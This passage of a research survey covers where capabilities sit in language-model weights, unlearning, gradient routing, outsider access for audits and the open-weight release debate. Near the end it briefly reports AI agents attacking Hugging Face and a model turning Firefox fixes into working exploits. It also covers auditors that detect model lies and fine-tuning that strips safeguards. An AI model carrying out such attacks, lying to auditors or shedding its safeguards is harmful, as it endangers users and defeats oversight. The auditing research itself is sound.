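The AUC scores are weaker evidence against the methods than they seem, because the masks are scattered at random over individual weights. Every layer and matrix contains roughly the same share of each mask, so a method could find exactly the right layer or neurons and still score about 0.5. Gradients also help little, because they do not show whether earlier training stored something in a particular weight.

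Ordinary training uses no such masks, and the resulting models may store information in a more orderly way or spread it more widely. Boglioni and colleagues also tried masks made of whole attention heads and neurons, and the models memorised about as well. The researchers preferred scattered masks because these make no assumptions about the architecture. Their result therefore shows that current methods cannot find scattered weights, but these methods might do better on knowledge that a model had concentrated in a few neurons.

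### Whether the erased data comes back

To see whether the details were gone, Boglioni and colleagues trained the unlearned models to answer questions about a separate set of invented people. They then asked up to 200 times about each of the 100 people the models should have forgotten, and counted a leak if the right detail appeared even once.

Models treated with AlphaEdit and MemFlex leaked many email addresses, those treated with SimNPO leaked fewer, and those treated with OracleGrad leaked the fewest. This is the basis for the claim, mentioned in the previous section, that unlearning aimed at the right weights resists recovery. Other results weaken the claim. SimNPO was as resistant as OracleGrad for phone numbers and driver's licences, although its AUC was close to chance, and the larger model leaked no phone numbers after treatment with MemFlex.

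The methods differ in training objective as well as location. Lee and colleagues changed only the location and found no difference in forgetting, but they did not test whether the knowledge came back. Running OracleGrad with the wrong masks would show how much of its advantage comes from knowing the location.

### Transformers with mostly zero weights

Another approach makes the location easier to find without fixing it in advance. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained models in which nearly all weights are zero. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero, leaving about one weight in 1,000 in the sparsest models. A neuron then has only a few connections, which makes the model less likely to spread one job over many neurons.

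The researchers trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still gave the right answers when they replaced everything else with its average activation. These circuits had about one sixteenth as many connections as those in ordinary models with the same overall loss. Removing a circuit alone made the model much worse at the task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

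The quotation-mark circuit is small enough to describe completely. One neuron detects that a quotation mark has occurred, and another detects which kind it is. An attention head uses the first neuron's output to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's output to the end of the string. These parts have 41 connections to the rest of the model, and the task uses nine of them.

Another circuit counts how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over the whole text. Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would dilute this average and make the model close the brackets wrongly. It did, and long lists caused the same error in ordinary models of similar ability. A correct prediction of this kind is better evidence that the circuit is understood than the circuit's size is.

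A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), reported that a substantial fraction of the surviving weights can be interpreted one by one, far more than in an ordinary model. The circuits still concern very small tasks, none on the scale of programming.

### Experts for separate subjects

Evidence suggests that the experts in a mixture-of-experts model, such as DeepSeek-V3, do not each handle one subject, so a researcher may not be able to find a capability by looking at which experts the router chooses. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) cites two findings from 2024. The router tends to send a given task to a small number of experts, so fine-tuning only those experts can be worthwhile, but this specialisation does not reliably separate subjects. The experts that matter most for one task may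 also serve many others. The paper also cites a 2025 attempt to train networks whose parts interact less, which produced smaller circuits but did not make the parts more specialised by task.

Developers can choose each expert's subject themselves. In DEMix, from 2021, each expert learns only from texts on its own subject, so developers can remove that subject by switching off the expert. But the experts share no feed-forward block, and an expert with few texts has to learn much about ordinary language from those texts alone. DEMix also depends on complete labels. When Cloud and colleagues left some of the stories about trees unlabelled, the general expert learned from them, and switching off the expert for trees improved the model's predictions on such stories.

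Roland and colleagues avoid both problems with a method called GRAM. They keep a large feed-forward block that is always on and add a small module for each special subject. Texts on that subject always update its module, but update the shared weights only some of the time. In a model with 800 million weights, they added modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Each module can be turned on or off separately, so one training run gives 16 versions of the model.

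With complete labels, GRAM performed almost as well as training a separate filtered model for each version, and so did a simpler method that trains a model on filtered data and then adds LoRA matrices for each subject. GRAM did better when Roland and colleagues switched on several subjects at once, and when they labelled only half of the data. With half the data labelled and the modules for the unwanted subjects switched off, the GRAM model had as much knowledge of those subjects as an ordinary model has after 60 per cent of its training. For filtering and for LoRA, the figure was 85 per cent. GRAM removed much more knowledge, but a model at 60 per cent of its training still has a good deal.

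### What these designs cost, and who uses them

The drawbacks of a design depend on how strictly it separates capabilities. GRAM performs nearly as well as an ordinary model on general text, but each of its four modules adds 49 million weights. Selective masking loses about 5 per cent of the computation and, in its strict form, most of the model's ability in the reserved subject. The drawbacks are much greater for sparse models, which Gao and colleagues call extremely inefficient to train and run and consider unlikely ever to match frontier models. So far they have been unable to keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They have also begun to train sparse models to imitate existing ordinary ones, so that the sparse models would not need to be competitive themselves, but the results are preliminary.

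GRAM has been tested on larger models than any other routing method, with up to five billion weights. Larger models separated the subjects better, but Roland and colleagues trained only one model at each of the two largest sizes. They also do not know whether the separation lasts through the fine-tuning that nearly every commercial model undergoes.

None of these papers describes a frontier model trained with gradient routing or with mostly zero weights, although Anthropic staff worked on both selective masking and GRAM. Roland and colleagues expect that the effort and added complexity may deter developers. Data filtering is simpler, and Shilov and colleagues report that frontier developers increasingly use it. Developers publish too little about their training for us to rule out that one has tried routing.

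A developer who adopted routing would know the location only of the subjects it had chosen before training. *Localization By Design via Semantic Dropout Masks*, a blog post by guydar, describes this as a recurring weakness of such designs. It proposes letting the meaning of each text determine which weights it updates, so that texts with similar meanings update overlapping sets. After training, the developer could find texts that show any given behaviour and look up the weights for it, but the idea is still an untested sketch.

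## What each level of access allows an outsider to find out

In every search described so far, the researchers had the model's weights, but some could have managed with less access. Bair and colleagues, for example, only needed to switch attention heads off and grade the model's answers. What an outsider can find out about a closed model therefore depends on which operations the developer allows.

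### Levels of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) describes access to a model in terms borrowed from software testing. With black-box access, an outsider can choose inputs and see the outputs. Grey-box access adds limited internal information, such as the probabilities of the output tokens. White-box access covers weights, activations, gradients and fine-tuning. "Outside-the-box" access covers information about how the developer made the model, such as its training data and code.

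These labels are too coarse to show what a researcher can locate, and people define them differently. Casper and colleagues count fine-tuning as white-box access. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) counts fine-tuning on one's own data as grey-box, and only fine-tuning with one's own loss function as white-box. The table therefore classifies access by what the outsider has. Each row assumes the outsider also has everything in the rows above it.

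| What the outsider has | What this adds to the search for a capability |
|---|---|
| Text only | Scores on tasks, but no localisation |
| Output probabilities | Finer measurement of behaviour, but no localisation |
| Fine-tuning through an interface | Effects of training one skill on other skills, but no localisation |
| Activations | Autoencoders and transcoders if the outsider can read activations; head removal and activation patching if the outsider can also change them |
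| Gradients | Quick importance scores for heads and neurons |
| Full weights | Importance scores for single weights and their removal, parameter decomposition, comparison of any versions the developer has released, and teaching a model new material in chosen weights |
| Weights with training data and checkpoints | Comparison of checkpoints throughout training, checks for memorised test questions, and repeating the training with chosen locations |

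Output probabilities let an outsider see how close a model came to the right answer, which the text alone doesn't show. A model that gives the right answer a probability of 0.4 and a model that gives it 0.01 may both print a wrong answer.

An outsider who fine-tunes a closed model through an interface changes its weights but cannot see them before or after training. This rules out comparing the two sets of weights, which is one of the main ways to locate a capability. If the interface only accepts training examples, the outsider also cannot control which weights the training changes, so methods such as gradient routing are impossible.

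An outsider who can only read a model's activations can train a sparse autoencoder on them. Testing whether the model depends on a particular attention head requires the ability to change activations too, because the tester has to replace the head's output while the model runs.

Reading activations can also reveal the weights. If a layer computes $y = Wx$ and $W$ has 4,096 columns, an outsider who records $x$ and $y$ for 4,096 sufficiently different inputs can solve for every weight in $W$. A developer who opened all activations would therefore come close to publishing the weights. Casper and colleagues warn that even sharing the products of weights and activations may allow outsiders to reconstruct the weights.

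Even the access described in the last row is limited to a single training run. Michaelov and colleagues point out that several runs of the same model from different random starting points support stronger conclusions. With several runs, researchers could check, for instance, whether arithmetic always ends up in the middle layers or did so once by chance.

### A cheap search that needs one missing switch

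Bair and colleagues searched for mathematics heads in 100 runs of 100 school-level word problems, which required 10,000 answers. That is a modest amount of computation, and a customer of a commercial model could easily send it that many questions.

But the customer could not tell the interface which heads to switch off in each run. In the earlier regression, $y \approx \beta_0 + \Phi x$, the table $\Phi$ records which heads were off. If no head is off in any run, every entry of $\Phi$ is zero, and the accuracies $y$ depend only on $\beta_0$, the accuracy of the intact model. All 100 runs then estimate $\beta_0$ and give no information about $x$, the effects of the heads. Asking more questions would only make that estimate more precise.

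A customer can't switch off a single attention head by writing a prompt. A confusing prompt may well lower the model's accuracy, but it changes the activations of many heads at once, by amounts the customer can't see.

### Why no set of questions can identify a neuron

One might still hope that enough questions would eventually reveal what each part of a model does. A simple argument shows that they can't. The feed-forward block of a model like Llama adds up the contributions of its neurons:

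$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{n} d_j\,\mathrm{SiLU}(g_j \cdot x)\,(u_j \cdot x)$$

Here $g_j$ and $u_j$ are the incoming weights of neuron $j$, and $d_j$ is its list of outgoing weights. A sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms, so if neurons 5 and 900 swap places, together with all their weights, the block gives the same output for every input, and so does the whole model. (On a computer, adding numbers in a different order can produce tiny rounding differences.)

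Suppose an outsider concludes from a model's answers that neuron 5 in some layer does arithmetic. If that neuron swapped places, along with its weights, with a neuron that does something else, the model would give the same answers, and the outsider would reach the same conclusion about neuron 5. At least one of the two conclusions must be wrong. Each layer of Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 neurons, and the number of ways to order them without changing the model's answers has more than 53,000 digits.

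*Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) traces this observation to a 1990 paper by Hecht-Nielsen. *Beyond the Permutation Symmetry of Transformers* (2025) applies it to the feed-forward blocks of transformers, and *Interfaces and Modules* (2026) lists swapping whole attention heads as another change that preserves the output. In Llama 3.1 8B, each group of four heads shares one set of key and value weights, so swapping heads within a group or swapping whole groups preserves the output.

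Identifying the role of a single weight is even harder. Zhao and colleagues show that, in the attention of the original transformer, one can multiply a head's query weights by almost any square matrix and undo the effect in its key weights. This can change every one of those weights without changing the attention scores.

### Same answers, different organisation

One objection to the reordering argument is that swapping two neurons changes their positions but not what each one does. The argument shows that a model's answers can't reveal a neuron's position, but perhaps they could still reveal whether some single neuron does arithmetic.

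Other changes also rule this out. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (Theiss, Saxe and colleagues, 2026) describes ways to duplicate, add and rescale neurons without changing a network's output. For example, in a network with neurons to spare, one can replace a neuron with two copies, each with half the original's outgoing weights, or add a pair of neurons that cancel each other out. The table shows three networks in which the same contribution, with a strength of 1, comes from one, two or three copies of a neuron.

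| Strength of each copy | Total | Total without the first copy | Total without the last copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1, 1 and −1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

These networks always give the same outputs, so no question can distinguish them. But a researcher who removes neurons gets different results from each. In the first network, removing a single neuron eliminates the whole contribution. In the second, removing either neuron halves it. In the third, removing one of the neurons doubles it. An outsider therefore cannot tell from the answers alone how much a capability depends on a single part.

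Theiss and colleagues measured how similar a network's internal responses are for each pair of inputs. These patterns of similarity can be nearly uncorrelated between networks that compute exactly the same function, and highly correlated between networks that compute different functions. So even an outsider who can read activations has to be careful about inferring from these patterns what a network computes. Theiss and colleagues' proofs cover networks with one hidden layer, but the examples in the table work in any layer, since the rest of the model receives only the total.

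For some networks, the outputs do contain enough information to find out which weights are responsible for which capabilities, though not where those weights are in the original network. *Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks* (2023) studies networks whose neurons replace negative numbers with zero and leave positive ones unchanged. It shows that for some of these networks, reordering the neurons and rescaling their weights are the only changes that leave the outputs the same. It also cites a 2020 proof by Rolnick and Kording that, under certain conditions, an outsider can work out the weights of such a network from its outputs, up to those two changes. The outsider would then have a working copy of the network and could remove its neurons one by one to see what each contributes.

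This is little help with a closed language model, which is not a network of this kind. A customer also sees answers to only a limited number of prompts, and two models can agree on all of those but differ on others. Theiss and colleagues show that the internal organisation would be much less ambiguous if training had picked the smallest weights that produce the same answers. But an outsider can't tell from the answers whether it did, because they would be the same either way.

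### What outputs can still show

Outputs remain the most direct evidence of what a model can do. Michaelov and colleagues accept a closed model's success on a problem as proof that some system can solve it. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) calls black-box access the necessary minimum for an audit, because the results are faithful to how the system would behave in practice. A study of the attention heads in an open model doesn't provide such direct evidence about a different, closed model.

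Outputs can also show which skills rise and fall together. Suppose that over ten versions of a closed model, the scores for programming and mathematics always move in the same direction, while the score for rhyming moves independently. We would expect this if programming and mathematics shared weights that rhyming doesn't use. But the same pattern could appear because the developer added code and mathematics to the training data at the same time, or because both tests require long, orderly answers, which some versions write better than others.

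Fine-tuning through an interface allows a better experiment, because the outsider controls the change. If training on code raises the mathematics score and training on an equal amount of poetry doesn't, the reason can't be that the developer happened to improve both skills at the same time. The two skills then have something in common, which could be shared weights but could also be a habit that helps with both, such as writing out intermediate steps.

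With fine-tuning, an outsider can also partly distinguish what a model can do from what it tends to do. Charnock and colleagues note that fine-tuning helps bring out abilities a model doesn't normally display, which gives a more reliable upper estimate of its capabilities.

### What commercial interfaces provide

In March 2026, Michaelov and colleagues wrote that some closed models' interfaces return the probability of the text the model has written, though many don't. They knew of no closed model that reports probabilities for tokens the user chooses, or for the whole vocabulary, since OpenAI's GPT-3 and AI21's Jurassic-1, both now withdrawn or superseded. They also knew of no closed model that supplies internal states. Some providers also offer fine-tuning. Charnock and colleagues mention GPT-4o, which customers could fine-tune through Microsoft's Azure service.

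Researchers have inferred a few facts about closed models from outside, such as the size of their internal vectors, but these facts don't show which weights are responsible for which capabilities.

Michaelov and colleagues group the difficulties of research on closed models into three problems. Each would also affect a search for a capability.

A provider can change a model without changing its name. GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's scores on one test of recognising prime numbers differed by up to 60 per cent between their March and June 2023 versions. If a provider did let outsiders switch attention heads off, but improved the model after the fiftieth of 100 runs, the regression would tend to wrongly attribute the lower scores in the first half to the heads that were off more often then.

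It is hard to tell which of a commercial product's capabilities come from its language model, because the product contains other parts too. It may add hidden instructions to the prompt, filter the answer, search the web or call a calculator. If someone removed the attention heads used for mathematics from a chatbot with a calculator, its score on sums might hardly fall, and the heads would seem unimportant. If a filter blocked an answer, the language model might seem to lack a capability that it has.

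The information restriction problem is that the interface doesn't supply what the method needs. This problem alone is enough to prevent localisation. A provider could solve the other two problems without revealing any weights, by keeping old versions available and offering the bare language model. Michaelov and colleagues say that closed models could then, in principle, be used to measure and compare performance, but not to study internal mechanisms.

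Downloaded weights largely avoid all three problems because they stay fixed, run without hidden additions and give access to every activation. But Michaelov and colleagues find that they are only sometimes enough for such research, which may also require the training data or code.

### Whether audits need internal access

The debate about access began mostly with audits, in which outsiders test a model for dangers or unfair behaviour. In 2024, Casper and colleagues argued that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. A finite number of questions can reveal a failure but can't rule out failures without further assumptions. Black-box access also hides the components of a system, so an auditor can't test a model separately from its filters.

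An auditor who wants to know whether a chatbot adapts its answers to the user's politics could compare many answers. With access to the chatbot's activations, the auditor could also train a classifier to predict from them whether the user has claimed to be conservative or liberal. If no classifier can do this, the chatbot is unlikely to treat the two groups differently. But a successful classifier doesn't show that the chatbot treats them differently, because a model may represent the user's politics without using that information in its answers.

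Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured how much internal access helps. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors, and varied three things: how far into the audited model each auditor could see, how many queries it could make, and how large it was. They set the auditors three tasks:

- To estimate how differently a classifier treats two groups, more queries and larger auditors helped more than internal access did.
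- To detect whether a developer had passed off a classifier's response to one input as its response to another, internal access was decisive.
- To detect lies by four language models with 24 to 72 billion weights, seeing the hidden layer nearest the output made the main difference. When the auditors faced kinds of lie they hadn't been trained on, deeper access did not always help.

Goyal and colleagues conclude that an auditor can sometimes make up for limited access with more data or computation. This is plausible for questions about what a model does, and it weakens the case for demanding full access in every audit. It doesn't apply to questions about where a capability lies, because two models can give the same answers to every possible prompt and still depend on different neurons.

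## What open-weight models make possible, and how far the findings carry over

Most public knowledge about which weights are responsible for which capabilities comes from models that anyone can download, because outsiders cannot work this out from a closed model's answers. Applying that knowledge to Claude or GPT means assuming that closed models resemble open ones internally. Outsiders cannot check this directly, but they can measure how far apart open and closed models are in ability, and how well findings about one open model carry over to others.

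### A fixed model that others can check

When a model can be downloaded, researchers can intervene on it, and different laboratories can study the same model. Bair and colleagues could so recognize two of their mathematics heads as ones Nikankin and colleagues had already studied. Two groups can compare results head by head only if the model stays the same between their experiments.

In 2023 researchers compared two versions of GPT-3.5, a closed model, and OpenAI has since withdrawn both. Michaelov and colleagues point out that once a model is retired, nobody can repeat the experiments done on it. Experiments on open-weight models are not always repeatable either, since a developer can replace or remove the files, and quantisation, hardware and software versions can all alter a result. Michaelov and colleagues advise researchers to record where and when they downloaded a model, and to keep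 a copy if they can.

Bair, Kum, Lee, Ramnauth and their colleagues all used Llama 3.1 8B, so some of their findings may apply only to Llama and not to language models in general.

### Watching a capability appear

Pythia, the fully open suite mentioned in the first section, contains models in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion weights. The research group EleutherAI trained them all on the same texts in the same order and released 154 checkpoints for each.

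Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, who built Pythia, tested whether models answer better when the terms in a question are common in the training text. They counted how often the numbers in a sum or the names in a trivia question occurred in that text. In models with at least 2.8 billion weights, accuracy began to rise with these counts after about 65,000 steps, a little under halfway through training. Earlier checkpoints showed no such link, and smaller models showed hardly any. This suggests that the larger models were recalling some of their answers, even to sums. The test required both the checkpoints and the training text.

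Ai2's OLMo models, on which Boglioni and colleagues built LACUNA, come with the same materials.

### Ready-made features and borrowed hardware

Training sparse autoencoders takes a lot of computation, so it helps if one group trains them and others reuse them. In 2024 Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a set of more than 400 autoencoders for its open-weight Gemma 2 models. They cover every layer of the versions with two and nine billion weights. Training them took about 15 per cent as much computation as training the nine-billion-weight model. Gemma Scope 2, released in December 2025, covers Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion weights and adds transcoders. A similar suite, Llama Scope, covers Llama 3.1 8B.

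Like all such tools, these suites describe activations and not weights, and they cover only the models that somebody chose to cover.

Some open-weight models are too large for a university's own machines. The US National Science Foundation funds the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), which keeps such models running on shared hardware. A researcher uses a library called NNsight to write a short program that specifies which activations to read or replace. NDIF runs the program on its copy of the model and returns the result, so researchers can do ablation and activation patching without downloading the model. According to Michaelov and colleagues, access is free, and Europe has a counterpart called eDIF.

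### How far open models lag behind closed ones

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In May 2026 it estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average since January. The gap was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

Individual scores are much less certain than this average suggests. Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6 and OpenAI's closed GPT-5.5 came out three days apart in April 2026 and scored 151.6 and 158.2. Epoch AI gives overlapping ranges of 148.4 to 159.3 for Kimi K2.6 and 155.4 to 165.8 for GPT-5.5.

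Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, made a newer estimate on 3 December, using an index from the company Artificial Analysis. He takes the day on which a model's weights became public and looks back to the first day on which a publicly available closed model had matched its score:

$$\text{lag} = t_{open} - \min\{\,t : s_{closed}(t) \ge s_{open}\,\}$$

Here $s_{open}$ is the open model's score, $t_{open}$ is its release date, and $s_{closed}(t)$ is the best closed score on day $t$. Kimi K3.1 Pro was released on 4 November and matched Claude Fable 5.1, which was then 64 days old. By 3 December no better open model had appeared, so the lag had grown to 93 days. Measuring the lag on release day therefore gives the figure most favorable to open models. Earlier lags at release were 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 95 for Kimi K3, with no steady trend.

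The lag also depends on the skill. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compares models on Epoch AI's index of cyber capabilities. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that the open-weight GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from February 2026 on narrow cyber tasks, but only one from November 2025 on longer simulated attacks. Epoch AI's page *Open-weight models* collects its work on the subject, including an earlier general estimate and a test in which models reason about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

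| Source and date | What it compares | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber capabilities | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cyber capabilities | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability | About 3 months |

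These estimates may be too low. A forum post, *How far behind are open models*, compares public benchmarks with private ones, whose questions developers cannot have seen, and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also notes that some companies that host open models may run them in a degraded form, which would make the gap look larger than it is. Raschka adds that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private.

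Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* forecasts that the gap could also widen, reaching nine months for Chinese developers, who release many of the leading open models. The reasons it gives are that the United States has tightened controls on chips and closed developers have made it harder to train other models on their outputs.

### The gap in size

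All these estimates describe the best open models, which localisation researchers seldom study. Most of the experiments so far used models with 1 to 14 billion weights. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, the largest open-weight release as of July 2026, has 2.8 trillion. That is 200 times as many as the largest model in Bair and colleagues' study. Kimi K3 uses 104 billion of its weights for each token, selecting 16 of 896 experts.

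Not every method becomes 200 times as expensive. In the theory behind Bair and colleagues' search, the number of runs needed to find $k$ important heads among $N$ grows roughly as

$$M \propto k \log(N/k)$$

Increasing the number of heads from about 1,000 to a hypothetical 10,000, with $k = 5$, raises $M$ by only about 40 per cent. Each token would take about 13 times as much computation as in Llama 3.1 8B, because Kimi K3 uses 104 billion weights per token instead of eight billion. The whole search would therefore take perhaps 20 times the computation, provided that still only a few heads matter and their effects are still additive.

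Memory is the greater obstacle. At two bytes per weight, Llama 3.1 8B takes up 16 gigabytes and fits on one graphics card. Kimi K3 would take up 5.6 terabytes and need 70 cards with 80 gigabytes each. Kum and colleagues' search also needs an importance score for every weight, which for Kimi K3 would add trillions of numbers. Full parameter decomposition would be even less feasible.

A search over attention heads would also miss most of Kimi K3, because most of the weights in a mixture-of-experts model belong to the experts. Switching off an expert may not show what it contributes, because the router can pick another expert to replace it. Backup heads in GPT-2 small similarly take over when other heads are removed.

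Researchers have used circuit analysis on models with well over 14 billion weights, but mostly inside the companies that own the models. In 2023 Lieberum and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied how Chinchilla, a closed model with 70 billion weights, answers multiple-choice questions. The tools still worked at that size, and the researchers found a small set of heads that pick out the letter of the right answer. But their explanation of how these heads work held only partly when they replaced the usual letters with random ones.

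### The gap in what developers disclose

Outsiders do not know how many weights the leading closed models have, how their layers are structured, what text they learned from, or how their developers trained them afterwards. This missing knowledge can't be expressed as a number, and it would still be missing if open models became as capable as closed ones. Two models with equal scores may have been trained differently, and a developer that used gradient routing, for example, could have put knowledge of a subject in a part of the network where no open model has it.

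Most developers of open-weight models also withhold their training data, but anyone can see the architecture, which shows how quickly the Llama design is ceasing to be typical. In Kimi K3, layers receive the residual stream from the layer before and can also read the streams of earlier layers through an attention score. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* describes this as a new channel along the model's depth that the paper's theory does not cover. In such a model, a head in layer 5 might influence layer 40 without going through the layers between, so a method that follows signals from one layer to the next could miss that influence. Closed models may contain similar changes that outsiders don't know about.

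### From one open model to the next

Bair and colleagues removed five heads for mathematics and five for programming from each of six open models. Their results allow a rough test of whether findings from open models carry over to closed ones, with open models standing in for the closed ones. The table gives the average loss as a share of each model's original score on GSM8K and MBPP.

| Model | Share of mathematics score lost | Share of programming score lost |
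|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52% | 20% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 62% | 23% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 69% | 21% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 51% | 100% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 73% | 93% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 50% | 91% |

If the Qwen models were closed, outsiders would have to use the Llama models to predict how removing attention heads affects them. The predictions would be decent for mathematics, since every model loses at least half its score when five heads are removed. They would be badly wrong for programming, because the Llama models lose about a fifth of their score, which suggests that the ability is spread out, while the Qwen models lose nearly all of theirs.

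A model's family matters far more here than its size. Even if the Qwen heads turn out to contribute to any long, orderly answer rather than to programming specifically, an outsider extrapolating from Llama would not have predicted that.

The three Llama models agree, but they are related, so they count as closer to one observation than to three. Meta made the two smaller ones by cutting down Llama 3.1 8B and training what was left on the outputs of larger Llama models. Bair and colleagues list ten universal heads, which every task needs, in the three models. All ten are in the first or second layer, in the last of the eight groups of heads that share key and value weights. The order of these groups is arbitrary, so models trained separately would agree on it only by chance. In the Qwen models, the universal heads are also in the first layer, but at unrelated positions (head 3 of 28 and head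 27 of 40). Early layers may well contain such heads in many models.

### Evidence that models resemble one another

Findings from one model may carry over to another if similar training on similar text leads to similar solutions. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, followed circuits for several small tasks through the training of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights. At every size, the same kinds of components appeared after similar amounts of text, and together they carried out much the same procedure. The heads that did each job could change during training while the procedure stayed the same. All these models had the same designers and data, so the study provides little evidence about models from different companies.

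Individual neurons match across models much less often. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2024) compared five GPT-2 models that differed only in their random starting points. Only 1 to 5 per cent of neurons had a close counterpart in the other models. If repeating the same training leaves most neurons without a match, a map of Llama's neurons will not apply to a closed model.

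Coarser patterns carry over better. Late layers learned usable facts better than early ones in all five models Ramnauth and Scassellati tested, each from a different developer, although the choice of model still mattered more than the kind of material.

Nikankin and colleagues found that the open models they studied add with the help of many neurons that respond to simple patterns, such as a result within a certain range or a number with a certain remainder. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers reported that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a closed model whose weights they could inspect, adds 36 and 59 along two paths, one estimating the rough size of the answer and the other working out the last digit. The two accounts are very similar, but they concern only short sums. They do not show that arithmetic occupies the same share of the weights in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in the open models, or that removing it would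 leave the same other capabilities intact.

### Reasons for doubt

Where a capability is located may change with scale, even within a model family. The head that handled multiple-choice questions about knowledge in Llama 3.2 3B had no counterpart in Llama 3.1 8B, which is less than three times as large. The gap in size between these models and a frontier model may be a hundred times larger.

Post-training, which turns a base model into a product, is another source of difference. Kum and colleagues found programming weights that survived mild changes, but commercial developers train their models much more heavily. However, Mukherjee and colleagues found that reinforcement learning left most stored weights unchanged in the released models they examined, so much of the layout from pretraining could remain. Small changes to certain weights can still alter what the other weights do.

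Some open models probably learned from closed ones, but findings about their weights may still not carry over. Tom's Hardware reports a widespread belief that Chinese laboratories train on the outputs of Western models, a practice called distillation, though several of the laboratories deny it. Distillation would make the models' answers more alike, but Theiss and colleagues proved that networks can give identical answers and be organised differently inside, so an open model that had copied Claude's answers perfectly could still do arithmetic with quite different weights.

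The evidence supports extending broad claims to closed models, for example that some heads matter far more for arithmetic than most others, or that early and late layers have different functions. It gives little support for extending claims about particular heads or neurons, or about how much of a capability depends on a few of them.

### A test that would settle it

The most direct way to test whether the findings carry over is to use them to make predictions about a particular closed model, specific enough to be proved wrong, and have someone with its weights check them. From the results above, one could predict that removing the best five heads would lower the closed model's GSM8K score by at least half and its scores on general tests by less than five points, while removing five random heads would reduce performance far less. One could also predict that the heads every task needs are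 in the first two layers. The results for programming vary too much between open models to support a useful prediction.

Researchers can already run most of this test on open models. They could make predictions from small dense models and check them on Kimi K3, which differs from Llama in size, developer and architecture. If the predictions failed there, nobody should rely on them for Claude or GPT. If they held across many unrelated open models, they would probably hold for a closed one too. A result from a single closed model could disprove a general claim, but could not confirm it for other companies' models.

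### Whether developers should release weights

Nearly everything in the preceding sections depends on some company's decision to publish weights, and people disagree about whether companies should. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) sets out both sides. In favor of publishing, outsiders can audit an open-weight model for flaws and check whether it does what the developer claims. Less wealthy groups can build on earlier work, and hospitals or governments can run a model without sending their data to anyone else.

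The risks come from the same freedom. Users can undo a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it, and even fine-tuning for a harmless purpose can weaken them by accident. Tse and colleagues add that one person can pass an altered model on to many others without the developer seeing it. Nobody can recall the weights, so if someone discovers a flaw, the developer can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone use it.

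Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, developed the framework with Z.AI, which makes the GLM models and has a commercial interest in open release. The framework leaves out the risk of losing control of AI systems, on the grounds that there is no substantial evidence that open release increases it. One could object that such evidence would come too late, because open release can't be reversed.

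Cyber attacks are currently the most concrete worry. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the updates, for about $1,000 each. Closed models have such abilities earlier, but their providers can watch for abuse and cut users off. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports AISI's warning that a shrinking lag between closed and open-weight models leaves defenders less time to prepare. On this view, the lag gives them a few months to fix weaknesses that the newest models can exploit.

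Defenders use open models too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the model-sharing company Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help fend off an attack by OpenAI's agents in 2026. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, of the safety organisation SaferAI, thinks this is overstated. He says that attackers can change tactics within a week but a hospital cannot, so the industry should not release dangerous capabilities openly.

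Localisation research adds more to the case for releasing some models than others. Small open models have made this field possible, and most of them are far from the frontier of dangerous capability. For the largest models, the benefit is so far mostly potential. Tse and colleagues argue that the hardware needed to run them limits misuse mainly to well-resourced groups, but the same hardware requirement keeps most academic laboratories from studying them. Shared services such as NDIF can help researchers study these models without making them easier for everyone to run. Only studies of models with trillions of weights would show whether open release brings the promised scrutiny at that scale.

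## How outsiders could study the weights of closed models

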